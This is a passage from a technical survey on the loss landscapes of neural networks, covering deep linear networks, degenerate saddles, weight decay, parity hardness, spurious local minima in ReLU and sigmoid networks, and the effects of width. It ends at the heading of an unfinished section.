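A deep linear network multiplies its input by $L$ weight matrices, so its output is $W_L\cdots W_1x$. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that with two layers every local minimum of the squared loss is global. Kawaguchi extended this to any depth in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016), under mild conditions on the data, and showed that every other critical point is a saddle. Laurent and von Brecht, in *Deep linear neural networks with arbitrary loss* (2017), proved that every local minimum is still global for any convex, differentiable loss, provided no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. If the convex loss is not differentiable everywhere, even a two-layer network can have a local minimum that is not global.

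Kawaguchi also proved that all saddles are strict with two layers. From three layers on, the origin is degenerate. The effect on training time already appears when every layer is a single number and the target is 1:

$$\tfrac12(w_1w_2\cdots w_L-1)^2 .$$

If all the weights equal $w$, the loss is $\frac12-w^L+\frac12w^{2L}$, so near the origin it is only about $w^L$ below its value at the origin. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights stay equal and grow at the rate $w^{L-1}(1-w^L)$. The table gives the time until the product of the weights reaches one half.

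| Layers | Growth rate near zero | Time from $w=0.01$ | Time from $w=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $w$ | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | $w^2$ | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | $w^3$ | 5,000 | 500,000 |

With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent takes about ten steps per unit of these times. The time grows as the logarithm of $1/w$ for two layers and as $w^{-(L-2)}/(L-2)$ for $L > 2$ layers.

The equal start matters because under gradient flow every $w_i^2$ changes at the same rate, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the product of the weights, so the differences $w_i^2-w_j^2$ stay constant. Only starts with weights of equal size can end at the origin, and the set of such starts has zero volume. Three weights starting at 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5 take a time of only about 8, because the third weight never drops below 0.5 and gives the other two a direction of negative curvature.

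### Starts that avoid the degenerate saddles

The same conservation law holds for matrices, and Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, build a convergence proof on it. They whiten the data, meaning that they transform the inputs so that their covariance matrix is the identity. The squared loss is then $\frac12\|W_L\cdots W_1-\Phi\|^2$ plus a constant, where $\Phi$ is the target matrix. They make two assumptions about the starting weights:

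- The layers are approximately balanced: $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}\approx W_jW_j^\top$ for each pair of neighbouring layers.
- The product $W=W_L\cdots W_1$ has a deficiency margin $c>0$, meaning that $\|W-\Phi\|\le\sigma_{\min}(\Phi)-c$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value.

The loss falls during training, so $W$ never moves further from $\Phi$ and its smallest singular value stays at least $c$. The singular values of each balanced layer are the $L$-th roots of those of $W$, so no layer becomes nearly singular. Under gradient flow, the loss then falls at a rate of at least $c^{2(L-1)/L}$ times the squared norm of its gradient with respect to $W$. This squared norm is twice the excess loss, so the excess loss shrinks exponentially. Gradient descent with finite steps needs a longer proof, because the steps slightly unbalance the layers.

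For three layers, $\|\Phi\|=1$ and $c=0.5$, the theorem requires balance to within $4\times10^{-5}$ and a step size of at most $6\times10^{-7}$. Its bound is then about ten million steps for each tenfold reduction in the loss.

Arora and colleagues show that training can fail if either assumption does not hold. With a single output and a small random initialisation, the chance of a positive margin is about one half, because the initialisation must lie on the target's side of the origin. When the input and output dimensions are both large, the chance is exponentially small.

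### Depth slows narrow networks, and width fixes it

In *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Shamir (2018) studies networks whose layers all have width one. The loss is a function $f$ of the product of the weights, for example $(x+1)^2$, which has its minimum at $-1$. He proves that from Xavier initialisation, a standard random start that here gives the weights mean zero and variance 1, gradient descent on a network of depth $k$ needs at least $\exp(\Omega(k))$ steps, with overwhelming probability, to get within a fixed constant of the minimum. This holds even with a step size exponential in $k$.

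The product of many such weights is tiny, typically about $10^{-14}$ at depth 50 with Gaussian weights. The derivative with respect to each weight is proportional to the product of all the others, so it is tiny too. The hard part of the proof is showing that the gradient stays tiny throughout a large region around the starting point.

Starting all the weights near 1 doesn't help if the target is negative. The weights shrink together, their product approaches zero, and training stalls until one weight turns negative. Shamir also proves a nearly matching upper bound for the squared loss. In experiments with $25\times25$ layers, depths from 2 to 8 and a target of minus the identity, he found signs of the same exponential growth for some random initialisations.

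Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, remove the exponential cost by widening the layers. Let $r$ be the rank of the input data, $\kappa$ the condition number of $X^\top X$ for the data matrix $X$, and $d_{\text{out}}$ the number of outputs. If the target matrix has bounded norm, a width of order

$$L\,r\,\kappa^3d_{\text{out}}$$

is enough, up to logarithms. With high probability, gradient descent from a Xavier start then gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss in about $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, as it does when it trains a single matrix.

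A random layer of width $m$ multiplies the squared length of a signal by the average of $m$ squared Gaussians, which differs from 1 by about $\sqrt{2/m}$. Over $L$ layers these errors add up to about $\sqrt{2L/m}$, so signals and gradients nearly keep their size at the start of training if $m$ is much larger than $L$. Du and Hu show that this also holds during training, using a matrix that describes how each step changes the predictions.

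For a network with ten layers and ten outputs trained on whitened CIFAR-10 images (rank 3,072), the required width is about 300,000 neurons per layer, times an unspecified constant. It is not known whether so much width is necessary. In *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (2021), Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz classify all the saddles and conclude that, under some conditions on the data, gradient descent does not encounter degenerate saddles in this wide setting. These saddles still exist, so the guarantee depends on the starting point.

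*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (Zhang and Peyré, 2026) gives an explicit convergence rate without requiring balanced initial weights or a small starting loss. If all weights start as independent Gaussians with variance $\sigma^2$, the excess loss under gradient flow falls at least as fast as $e^{-4\sigma^2\kappa t}$ in the limit of infinite width, where $\kappa$ is the constant in the PL inequality for the loss as a function of the product matrix. Nearly the same rate holds when the width is proportional to the number of inputs plus outputs.

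Some condition on the initialisation is necessary, because training never moves if no neuron has any weight on the second input or the second output and the target connects exactly those two. The guaranteed rate can also be very pessimistic. With one input, one output, a target of 1 and $\sigma=0.01$, it ensures that the loss falls to a quarter of its starting value by time 3,500, but in the infinite-width limit this happens by about time 5.

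### Weight decay trades degenerate saddles for spurious minima

Weight decay changes the landscape of deep linear networks. For three scalar layers and a target of 1, the loss becomes

$$(w_1w_2w_3-1)^2+\frac{\lambda}{3}(w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2).$$

Near the origin, the penalty is quadratic in the weights, while the term that lowers the loss as the weights grow is cubic, so the origin is a local minimum for every $\lambda>0$.

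| Strength of decay | All weights zero | Non-zero solution |
|---|---|---|
| $0<\lambda<1.19$ | Spurious local minimum | Global minimum |
| $1.19<\lambda<1.42$ | Global minimum | Spurious local minimum |
| $\lambda>1.42$ | Global minimum | None |

From equal weights of 0.01, gradient flow escapes the origin if $\lambda$ is below about 0.03 and otherwise shrinks the weights to zero. Without weight decay, it escapes from the same start after a time of about 50, half the earlier 99 because this loss has no factor of $\frac12$.

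The general case is similar. According to *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025), two-layer networks with weight decay have a benign landscape. With three or more layers, every critical point is a local minimum or a strict saddle, unless the product of the decay strengths equals one of finitely many values set by the depth and the target's singular values. In the scalar example the exceptional value is $\lambda\approx1.42$, where the non-zero solution disappears. Almost every choice of weight decay therefore removes the degenerate saddles, but gradient descent may then converge to a spurious local minimum.

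Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, show that for almost every target, all global minima compute the same matrix. They also derive the threshold above which this matrix is zero (1.19 in the example).

### Tree tensor networks

Deep linear networks cannot compute any function that is hard to learn, so studying their landscapes cannot explain how such hardness arises. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study tree tensor networks, which can compute such functions but are simple enough to analyse. Each node in the tree uses an array of weights to combine the vectors it receives into one vector, which it passes towards the root. The output is linear in each incoming vector separately but not in all of them together, just as $xy$ is linear in $x$ and in $y$ separately.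 If the tree is a single path, the network is a deep linear network.

These networks can compute logic. If the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ represent the bits 0 and 1, a node with two inputs has $2\times2\times2=8$ weights. The node computes exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, if each weight is 1 when its output index is the exclusive or of its input indices, and 0 otherwise. A tree of $n-1$ such nodes computes the parity of $n$ bits, that is, whether the number of ones is odd. For 64 bits this takes only 504 weights.

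### Why gradient methods cannot learn parities

Furman and colleagues rely on a theorem that Kearns published in 1998. It concerns algorithms that see the data only through statistical queries, meaning averages over all possible examples with a small error. Gradient descent is such an algorithm if it computes its gradients with limited precision. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose an unknown subset of $n$ random bits, and let the label $y$ be $1$ if the subset contains an even number of ones and $-1$ otherwise. There are $2^n$ possible subsets.
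2. Let $f$ be the network's output and $g$ its derivative with respect to one weight. The gradient of the squared loss for that weight is the average of $fg$ minus the average of $yg$. Only the average of $yg$ depends on the unknown subset.
3. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of the averages of $yg$ for all $2^n$ parities therefore add up to the average of $g^2$, by the same rule that gives the length of a vector from its coordinates. If $g$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, at most $1/\tau^2$ parities give an average larger than $\tau$ in size.
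4. For every other parity, an error of $\tau$ can hide the average completely. A reply of zero is then a valid answer, and it rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ subsets.

With 100 bits there are about $10^{30}$ subsets. If the error is $10^{-6}$, each weight's gradient rules out at most $10^{12}$ of them. A network with a million weights therefore needs around $10^{12}$ steps to rule out most of the subsets.

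The argument does not depend on the network's architecture, so it also covers ReLU networks. Similar results hold for stochastic gradient descent with limits on batch size and precision. Other algorithms can learn parities easily. Given slightly more than $n$ examples, solving linear equations modulo 2 usually identifies the subset.

### Minimum-norm local minima are global

Furman and colleagues rule out spurious local minima as the cause of this difficulty when the weights have minimum norm. A weight setting has minimum norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. In the scalar chain, this means that all the weights have equal size. For any tree, it is equivalent to a balance condition at each connection, like the one that Arora and colleagues use. Gradient flow preserves this balance.

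Their main theorem is that every minimum-norm local minimum is global, with zero loss, for every target that the network can represent. The proof shows that any other minimum-norm critical point has a way down:

- If the network computes the wrong function at a critical point, some connection does not use all of its dimensions.
- Minimum norm forces the weights at both ends of that connection to be zero in the unused direction. Without this condition, one end could hold weights that have no effect on the output.
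- Take a connected group of $N$ nodes joined by such connections, and change all of them by an amount $t$ along the unused directions. If only some of the nodes change, a changed node borders an unchanged one, whose zero weights cancel the effect. The output changes only when all $N$ nodes change together, and the change is then $t^NU$ for some array $U$.
- If $R$ is the current error, the loss changes by $t^N\langle R,U\rangle+\frac12t^{2N}\|U\|^2$, up to a constant factor. Since $R$ is not zero, some choice of $U$ makes the first term negative, and the loss falls for small $t$.

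For the scalar chain at the origin, $N=L$ and the formula becomes $-t^L+\frac12t^{2L}$, as before. The saddle is flatter when more nodes must change together.

The proof assistant Lean has checked a formal proof of the theorem, produced using Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Lean has also checked the result that a critical point is global if every connection uses all its dimensions. The formalisation exposed a gap in the written proof for the case where the target is zero, which Furman and colleagues then fixed.

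Their definition of "benign" is weaker than the one above because it allows degenerate saddles and covers only minimum-norm points. They give an example of a spurious local minimum without minimum norm, in a tree with one central node and three leaves. The central node holds weights that currently have no effect. Growing the missing part of the output to size $s^3$ activates those weights and causes errors that add about $s^2$ to the loss, so no small change to the weights lowers it. A path along which the loss never rises still leads from any such point to a lower loss, but it may begin with a long flat stretch.

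A random initialisation almost never has exactly minimum norm, and gradient flow preserves any initial imbalance. Weight decay removes the imbalance exponentially fast, but the theorem is about the loss without weight decay. In deep linear networks, which are tree tensor networks, weight decay turns the saddle at the origin into a local minimum.

The other assumptions matter too. If the network cannot represent the target, even the problem of finding the best approximation by a single product of vectors can have spurious minima. Networks whose connections form a ring can also have them.

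### A very flat saddle for parity

If the local minima are harmless, the difficulty could come from degenerate saddles. Furman and colleagues examine the parity of all $n$ bits, where $n$ is a power of two, and set every weight to one half. The network then gives 0 and 1 equal weight on every input, so its output carries no information about parity. They prove that this point is a saddle of order at least $n/2$, compared with order 1 for a strict saddle. This means that moving a small distance $s$ from it lowers the loss by at most a constant times $s^{n/2+1}$.

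The proof relies on the remaining error depending on all the bits at once. An unchanged leaf treats every value of its two bits alike, which cancels any progress on that error. All $n/2$ leaves and the root must therefore change together, which means 33 nodes for 64 bits. As a rough comparison, a chain of 33 scalar weights starting at 0.01 would escape in a time of about $10^{60}$. The true order may be higher. Furman and colleagues conjecture that it is $n-2$, which is consistent with numerical checks for 4 and 8 bits.

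This does not prove that the saddle causes the hardness. Kearns's theorem is about an unknown parity among $2^n$, while the saddle belongs to one fixed parity, which a learner could have built in. Furman and colleagues do not show that training from a typical start comes near the saddle, or prove how long noisy training takes to leave it. A general method for escaping degenerate saddles is unlikely to solve the problem, because checking higher derivatives can itself be intractable. Furman and colleagues cite a proof by Anandkumar and Ge that finding a point that passes the fourth-order test for a local minimum can be NP-hard.

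The hardness result and the landscape theorems also concern the average loss over all possible inputs, not the training loss on a finite set of examples. A large enough network can memorise the parity labels of any finite training set, just as image networks fit random labels, and so reach zero training loss without learning parity.

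## Spurious local minima in nonlinear networks and the effect of width

Linear networks and wide enough quadratic networks have no spurious local minima, but ReLU networks have them at every width on almost every data set. Extra neurons still help a great deal, because they make these minima harder to reach and turn many of them into saddles.

### Dead neurons and linear regions

The simplest bad minima come from ReLU neurons that output zero on every training example. Take the network $f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_rx)$ with one input and the examples $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. A single neuron with $a_1=w_1=1$ fits both. But if every $w_r$ is negative, every neuron outputs zero on both examples, so the network does too and the loss is 1.25. Small changes to the weights don't change the loss, as in the earlier example with a single ReLU neuron, so these settings form a plateau of spurious local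 minima.

This plateau exists at any width, but a wider network is less likely to start on it. If the signs of the $w_r$ are random, the chance is $2^{-m}$, or about one in a million for 20 neurons.

A ReLU network can also get stuck with all its neurons on. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, prove this under mild assumptions:

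- The network has one output and one hidden layer of at least two neurons, with biases, and the loss is squared error.
- The inputs are distinct, and no linear function plus a constant fits the labels exactly.
- The activation is a ReLU, or any function made of two straight pieces that meet at zero with different slopes (one positive, the other at least zero).

The loss then has infinitely many spurious local minima, with the same loss as linear regression.

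For example, the best straight-line fit to the points $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ is the constant $\frac23$, with a loss of $\frac19$. Two hidden neurons with input weights 0, biases $\frac53$ and 1, output weights 1 and 0, and an output bias of $-1$ compute this constant. Both neurons are on for every example and stay on after any small change to the weights, so the network still computes a straight line on the data. No line has a lower loss, so these weights are a local minimum. It is not a global minimum, because $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)$ fits all three points exactly.

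To show that such a point is never a global minimum, Yun and colleagues construct a better network. The errors of linear regression add up to zero. Suppose some threshold separates the predictions into a lower and an upper group whose errors do not each add up to zero. If $z$ is a prediction minus the threshold, then

$$\sigma(z+\gamma)-\sigma(\gamma-z)=\begin{cases}z+\gamma & \text{if } z\ge|\gamma|\\ z-\gamma & \text{if } z\le-|\gamma|.\end{cases}$$

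Two neurons can therefore shift the two groups by a small amount $\gamma$ in opposite directions, and one sign of $\gamma$ lowers the loss. The case without such a threshold, which includes the example above, needs a longer argument. Even a tiny difference between the two slopes of the activation is enough to create spurious minima, so the result that linear networks have none does not extend to slightly nonlinear ones.

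*On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) extends this to any depth. The networks have one output, at least two neurons in every hidden layer, and continuous, non-polynomial activations that are affine with non-zero slope on some interval. The target can be any continuous non-affine function, given on a finite sample or a continuous range of inputs. The loss must be differentiable, with a non-zero derivative wherever the prediction is wrong, and a best affine fit must exist. Under these conditions, a network with $P$ weights and $d$ inputs has a set of spurious local minima of dimension at least $P-d-1$, all with the same loss as the best affine fit.

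If some layer's activation is also constant on an interval, as the ReLU is, the local minima include a set of dimension at least $P-1$ on which the loss equals that of the best constant predictor. This second result holds at any width and for every non-constant target, and it generalises the plateau caused by dead neurons.

Their proof that these minima are not global uses the universal approximation theorem, which states that sufficiently wide networks can approximate any continuous function. The theorem implies that the functions a fixed network can compute never all lie on one side of a hyperplane in function space. A better weight setting must therefore exist, and the proof does not need to construct it.

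All these minima are poor, since their loss is no lower than that of linear regression. The networks that fit 50,000 random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment clearly did not end at one of them. The theorems rule out a benign landscape for ReLU networks, but they don't show how often training gets stuck.

### Smooth activations

Bad minima of this kind require linear pieces in the activation, but networks with smooth activations can also have spurious local minima. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, disproved a classical result that a one-hidden-layer sigmoid network with at least as many neurons as examples has no spurious local minima.

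A small case of their idea can be checked by hand. Consider the network $\sum_{r=1}^m v_r\,s(w_rx+b_r)$ with $m\ge3$ neurons and the sigmoid $s(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, trained on the examples $(-1,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,0)$. If every $w_r=0$ and $b_r=-1$, and the output weights are equal, positive and scaled to make the output 1 everywhere, the loss is 1, although three neurons are enough to reach zero.

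The errors at the three inputs are $1$, $-2$ and $1$. They add up to zero, and so do their products with $x$. A change in the output of the form $\alpha+\beta x$ therefore cannot lower the loss. The output would have to bend downwards, falling at $-1$ and $1$ relative to its value at 0. For small changes to the weights, the bend in the output is about

$$\frac{x^2}{2}\sum_{r=1}^m v_r\,s''(b_r)\,w_r^2 .$$

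This is never negative, because $v_r>0$ and the sigmoid curves upwards at $-1$. No small change lowers the loss, so the point is a spurious local minimum for any number of neurons.

The general theorem shows that, for almost all inputs, some choice of labels creates a spurious local minimum. It applies to networks of any depth and width whose last hidden layer has at least two neurons. The activation needs only one point where its value, slope and curvature are all non-zero and near which it is twice differentiable. The number of examples $n$ must be at least 3 and larger than $d^2/2+3d/2$ for inputs of dimension $d$. CIFAR-10 images have $d=3{,}072$, so the theorem requires more than 4.7 million examples, while the training set has 50,000.

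The labels in this theorem must satisfy exact equations, which random labels do with probability zero. Ding and colleagues remove this restriction for sigmoid networks with one input, one hidden layer and at least as many neurons as examples. For these networks, the set of labels that create a spurious minimum has positive volume when there are more than five examples.

The construction needs at least three examples, since two errors at different inputs can satisfy both equations only if they are zero. Ding and colleagues prove that, for many common activations, sufficiently wide one-hidden-layer networks have no spurious minima with one or two examples. They first conjectured that this would hold for larger data sets, and found the counterexample when their proof failed at three examples.

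### When one network learns from another

Worst-case labels may say little about ordinary ones. In a teacher-student problem the labels come from a network of known size, so a perfect fit always exists. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study the loss

$$F(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(w_i^\top x)-\sum_{j=1}^k\sigma(v_j^\top x)\Bigr)^2,$$

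where the inputs $x$ are standard Gaussian vectors and the teacher's $k$ weight vectors $v_j$ are orthogonal with length 1. This is the average loss over the whole distribution rather than over a finite sample. Averaging smooths out the kinks, so the loss is twice differentiable wherever no student neuron is zero.

They prove that $F$ has spurious local minima when student and teacher both have between 6 and 20 neurons. The proof is partly by computer. Gradient descent first finds a point with positive loss and a tiny gradient, of norm at most $\varepsilon$. The software then proves that the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least some $\lambda>0$ and that the third derivatives are at most $B$, with strict bounds on rounding errors. At distance $t$ from the point, the loss is higher by at least

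$$t\left(\frac{\lambda t}{2}-\frac{Bt^2}{6}-\varepsilon\right).$$

If this is positive for some $t$, the loss everywhere on a small sphere is higher than at its centre, so there is a local minimum inside it. The result also holds in any higher input dimension, and with high probability for random Gaussian teacher vectors if the dimension is large enough.

With six neurons, the minimum they found has a loss of 0.025. Always predicting the teacher's mean output would give a loss of 1.02, so the student has learned most of the function. Five student neurons each nearly match a different teacher neuron, with a component of 0.99 along it. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron, with a component of $-0.60$ along it. The other five compensate by leaning towards that teacher neuron, with components of 0.31 each.

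Safran and Shamir also ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each student network size up to 20 neurons. The table shows how often these runs ended at a spurious local minimum.

| Teacher neurons | Same number of student neurons | One extra | Two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | 0% |

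One extra neuron helps less and less as the networks grow. The experiments stop at 20 neurons, so they do not show how many extra neurons a larger network would need.

### Families of minima

In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli explain where training gets stuck in the same problem. For Gaussian inputs, the loss depends on the weights only through the inner products between student neurons and those between student and teacher neurons. With 17 neurons in each network, there are 442 of these inner products, whatever the input dimension. Under gradient flow they obey a closed set of differential equations, which Huang and colleagues solved numerically from 10,000 random starts.

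The final losses cluster at a few levels. Each level corresponds to the number of student neurons that point away from their teacher neuron, called anti-aligned neurons. The aligned neurons adjust until they cancel the error, as in the six-neuron example, and the gradient on the anti-aligned neurons vanishes. The table gives the share of runs with 17 teacher neurons that ended in each family.

| Anti-aligned neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
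|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0.00% |

Adding one neuron eliminates the family of spurious minima with a single anti-aligned neuron, but families with two or more remain. In these minima the extra neuron takes part in the cancellation, so they are not just the old minima with an idle neuron added.

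The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. In a separate comparison of optimisers in the same paper, gradient descent reached the global minimum in 64.18% of runs with 18 student neurons and in only 77.50% with 19. Also training the output weights raised the 19-neuron success rate to 99.48%.

The results also hold for stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at every step, if the learning rate shrinks as the input dimension grows. They depend more on the activation function. Leaky ReLU networks, whose neurons have a small slope for negative inputs, also had anti-aligned neurons, but a few runs with a sigmoid-shaped activation had none.

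### How an extra neuron turns a minimum into a saddle

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, prove that a single extra neuron can be enough to escape a spurious local minimum. If a student neuron $w$ is split into two, $\alpha w$ and $(1-\alpha)w$ with $0<\alpha<1$, the network computes the same function, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Splitting a neuron at a local minimum gives a critical point, but the weights can now change in new directions.

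Suppose the two parts move by $tu$ and $-tu$ for some vector $u$. Since $\sigma(p)+\sigma(q)\ge\sigma(p+q)$, the output never falls, and it rises only on inputs where one part is on and the other off. These inputs form a thin band around the boundary $w^\top x=0$. The band's width and the rise within it are both of order $t$, so the loss changes by a term of order $t^2$, whose sign depends on the student's error on the boundary, plus terms of order $t^3$. If the student's output on the boundary is too low on average, weighted by $(u^\top x)^2$, the loss falls and the point is a strict saddle.

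Safran and colleagues show that at least one neuron meets this condition if the student has no more neurons than the teacher and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most $k$. In the six-neuron example, the lengths add up to 5.98. The bound is not proved for every minimum, but it held at every minimum that gradient descent found in their hundreds of runs for each size from 6 to 100 neurons. At all of those minima, splitting any neuron produced a saddle.

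The theorem covers only minima carried over from a narrower network to a wider one. New minima can appear in the wider network, like the surviving families above. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) studies several infinite families of symmetric minima, which exist for networks with six or more neurons. Adding two neurons turns all of these minima into saddles, and a single extra neuron is enough for one of the families.

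### Slower convergence near the global minimum

Extra neurons worsen the loss landscape near the global minima. With equal numbers of student and teacher neurons, Safran and colleagues prove that the loss is strongly convex near every global minimum, with curvature at least $\frac14-\frac1{2\pi}\approx0.09$ in every direction (for a loss without the factor $\frac12$). Gradient descent that starts close enough therefore converges exponentially fast. With even one extra neuron, the loss is not convex and does not satisfy the PL inequality in any neighbourhood of a global minimum at which no student neuron is zero.

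The reason is again a split neuron. If two student neurons share one teacher neuron and tilt by $\epsilon$ in opposite directions, the output is wrong by about $\epsilon$ on a band of width about $\epsilon$, so the loss is of order $\epsilon^3$. The gradient norm is of order $\epsilon^2$, so its square is of order $\epsilon^4$, much smaller than the loss for small $\epsilon$. If this scaling holds throughout the final approach, the loss under gradient flow falls only like $1/t^3$ in time $t$.

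Such directions are rare. Safran and colleagues show that in most directions the loss still curves upwards towards the minimum, up to a small error term. They conjecture that this term is never harmful, and numerical tests support the conjecture. Under a similar assumption, they prove that perturbed gradient descent converges from any starting point in a small neighbourhood of the global minimum. When the smoothness and curvature constants are 1, their bound on the number of steps needed to reach a squared distance of 0.1 is about 94 million. The proof does not cover how training reaches that neighbourhood.

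### No bad valleys in very wide networks

Very wide networks have a weaker property than a benign landscape. A spurious valley is a connected region of weights with loss at most $c$, for some $c$, that contains no global minimum. If there are none, a path along which the loss never rises leads from every point to a global minimum, provided that one exists. Sun and colleagues review two theorems for networks of any depth whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples:

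- There are no spurious valleys if the inputs are distinct and the activation is strictly monotonic, takes every real value and satisfies a mild independence condition.
- For any continuous activation and any convex loss, there are no bad basins, which are bounded sets of weights that contain no global minimum but have a lower loss than all the points around them. The inputs must differ from each other in at least one shared coordinate.

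The ReLU is not strictly monotonic, so only the second theorem covers it. For CIFAR-10, both require 50,000 neurons in the last hidden layer.

With one hidden layer of $m\ge n$ neurons, the path can be built in three stages. Let $Z$ be the $n\times m$ matrix of the hidden neurons' outputs on the examples.

1. If $Z$ has rank below $n$, its columns are linearly dependent. The output weights can then change without any effect on the predictions until one of them reaches zero.
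2. The neuron with output weight zero no longer affects the output, so its input weights can change freely until its column increases the rank of $Z$. Repeating these two stages raises the rank to $n$.
3. Now some choice of output weights fits every label exactly. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it falls along the straight line to that choice.

The loss is constant during the first two stages, so the gradient has no component along them. In the sigmoid example, we can start at the spurious minimum, lower one neuron's output weight to $-1$ and raise the others to keep the output at 1. The loss stays at 1 throughout. Changing that neuron's input weight then bends the output downwards and reduces the loss.

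Gradient descent never follows this path, because the gradient at the minimum is zero. Gradient flow that starts close enough to the minimum stays nearby and converges to a point that also has loss 1. The same is true near any local minimum of a loss that can be written locally as a power series. So at every width, gradient flow fails to reach zero loss from a set of starting points with positive volume, even though each of them has a path to zero loss along which the loss never rises.

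The classical result that Ding and colleagues disproved contained the same gap. Its proof showed that a strictly descending path to a global minimum exists from any point after an arbitrarily small perturbation, but this does not imply the result's claim that no spurious local minimum exists. Sun and colleagues still expect the absence of bad basins to matter in practice, because the remaining spurious minima are flat in some directions and may attract training only weakly. This is a conjecture about how the algorithm behaves, which the landscape theorems do not prove.

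Ruling out bad basins in general requires some such width, because for any $n$ distinct scalar inputs, there are labels and a one-hidden-layer network with $n-1$ neurons for which the loss has a strict spurious minimum.

### Kinks, saddles and finite samples

On finite samples, the loss of a ReLU network has kinks. Cheridito and colleagues extend the theorems on strict saddles to some ReLU networks by using one-sided derivatives wherever the gradient does not exist. To check that most saddles are strict, they use the full list of critical points for affine targets from *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2021).

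Their network has one input and $N$ hidden neurons, with $N$ even, and the loss is the integral of the squared error over an interval $[\alpha,\beta]$. If the target has slope $c$, they prove that for almost every step size and start, gradient descent that converges to a loss below

$$\frac{c^2(\beta-\alpha)^3}{12\,(N-1)^4}$$

in fact converges to zero loss. For the target $x$ on $[0,1]$ and two neurons, the threshold is $\frac1{12}$, the loss of the best constant. With ten neurons it is about $1.3\times10^{-5}$, so the guarantee applies only to runs that are already almost perfect. Because the loss is an integral, it also avoids most of the kinks of a finite sample.

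For smooth losses, a benign landscape on the whole distribution usually carries over to a large sample, because the gradients and Hessians of the two losses become close. This can fail when the loss has kinks. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, study phase retrieval with the absolute error in place of the square:

$$F_n(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl|(a_i^\top x)^2-(a_i^\top x^\star)^2\bigr| .$$

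The $a_i$ are random Gaussian vectors and $x^\star$ is the unknown vector, with length 1. The loss averaged over the distribution of the $a_i$ has a benign landscape. Its only critical points other than $\pm x^\star$ are the origin and a sphere of strict saddles with radius about 0.44 in the hyperplane orthogonal to $x^\star$.

In every fixed dimension $d\ge4$, the loss on a sample has spurious local minima with a probability that stays above 0.136 as $n$ grows. Their expected number grows at least as fast as $n^{d/2-1}$. The minima that Wang and colleagues construct lie near the sphere of saddles and approach it as the sample grows. They are sharp, meaning that the loss rises at least linearly around them.

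A one-dimensional example shows how sampling noise can create a local minimum. Let the sample loss be $-t^2+\bar a|t|$, where $\bar a$ is the average of $n$ standard Gaussian samples. The expected loss is $-t^2$, which has a maximum at zero. But for every $n$, $\bar a$ is positive with probability one half, and then $\bar a|t|$ exceeds $t^2$ near zero, which makes zero a local minimum. More data shrinks the basin around this minimum but doesn't make it less likely to occur. With 10,000 examples, $\bar a$ is typically about 0.01 in size, so when it is positive the basin extends about 0.005 to either side and is only about $2.5\times10^{-5}$ deep. Random noise in $t$ slightly larger than 0.005 would be enough to escape it.

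Saddles are less of an obstacle in this problem. Wang and colleagues prove that if $n\ge2d$, then with probability one every critical point of the sample loss is either a strict local minimum or an active strict saddle. At an active strict saddle, the loss is smooth with negative curvature along some surface and rises sharply away from that surface, as $|x|-y^2$ does at the origin. Earlier work proves that some subgradient methods with added noise avoid such saddles, so here they can converge only to local minima, including the spurious ones.

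The training loss of a ReLU network has similar kinks. When neuron $r$ switches on for training example $i$, the slope of the loss jumps by an amount proportional to $a_r\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)/n$. A positive jump makes a kink like that of $|t|$, which can hold the weights in place. But phase retrieval with the absolute error is a different problem, and how often such kinks trap ReLU networks trained with squared error is still an open question.

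## Convergence proofs for very wide networks

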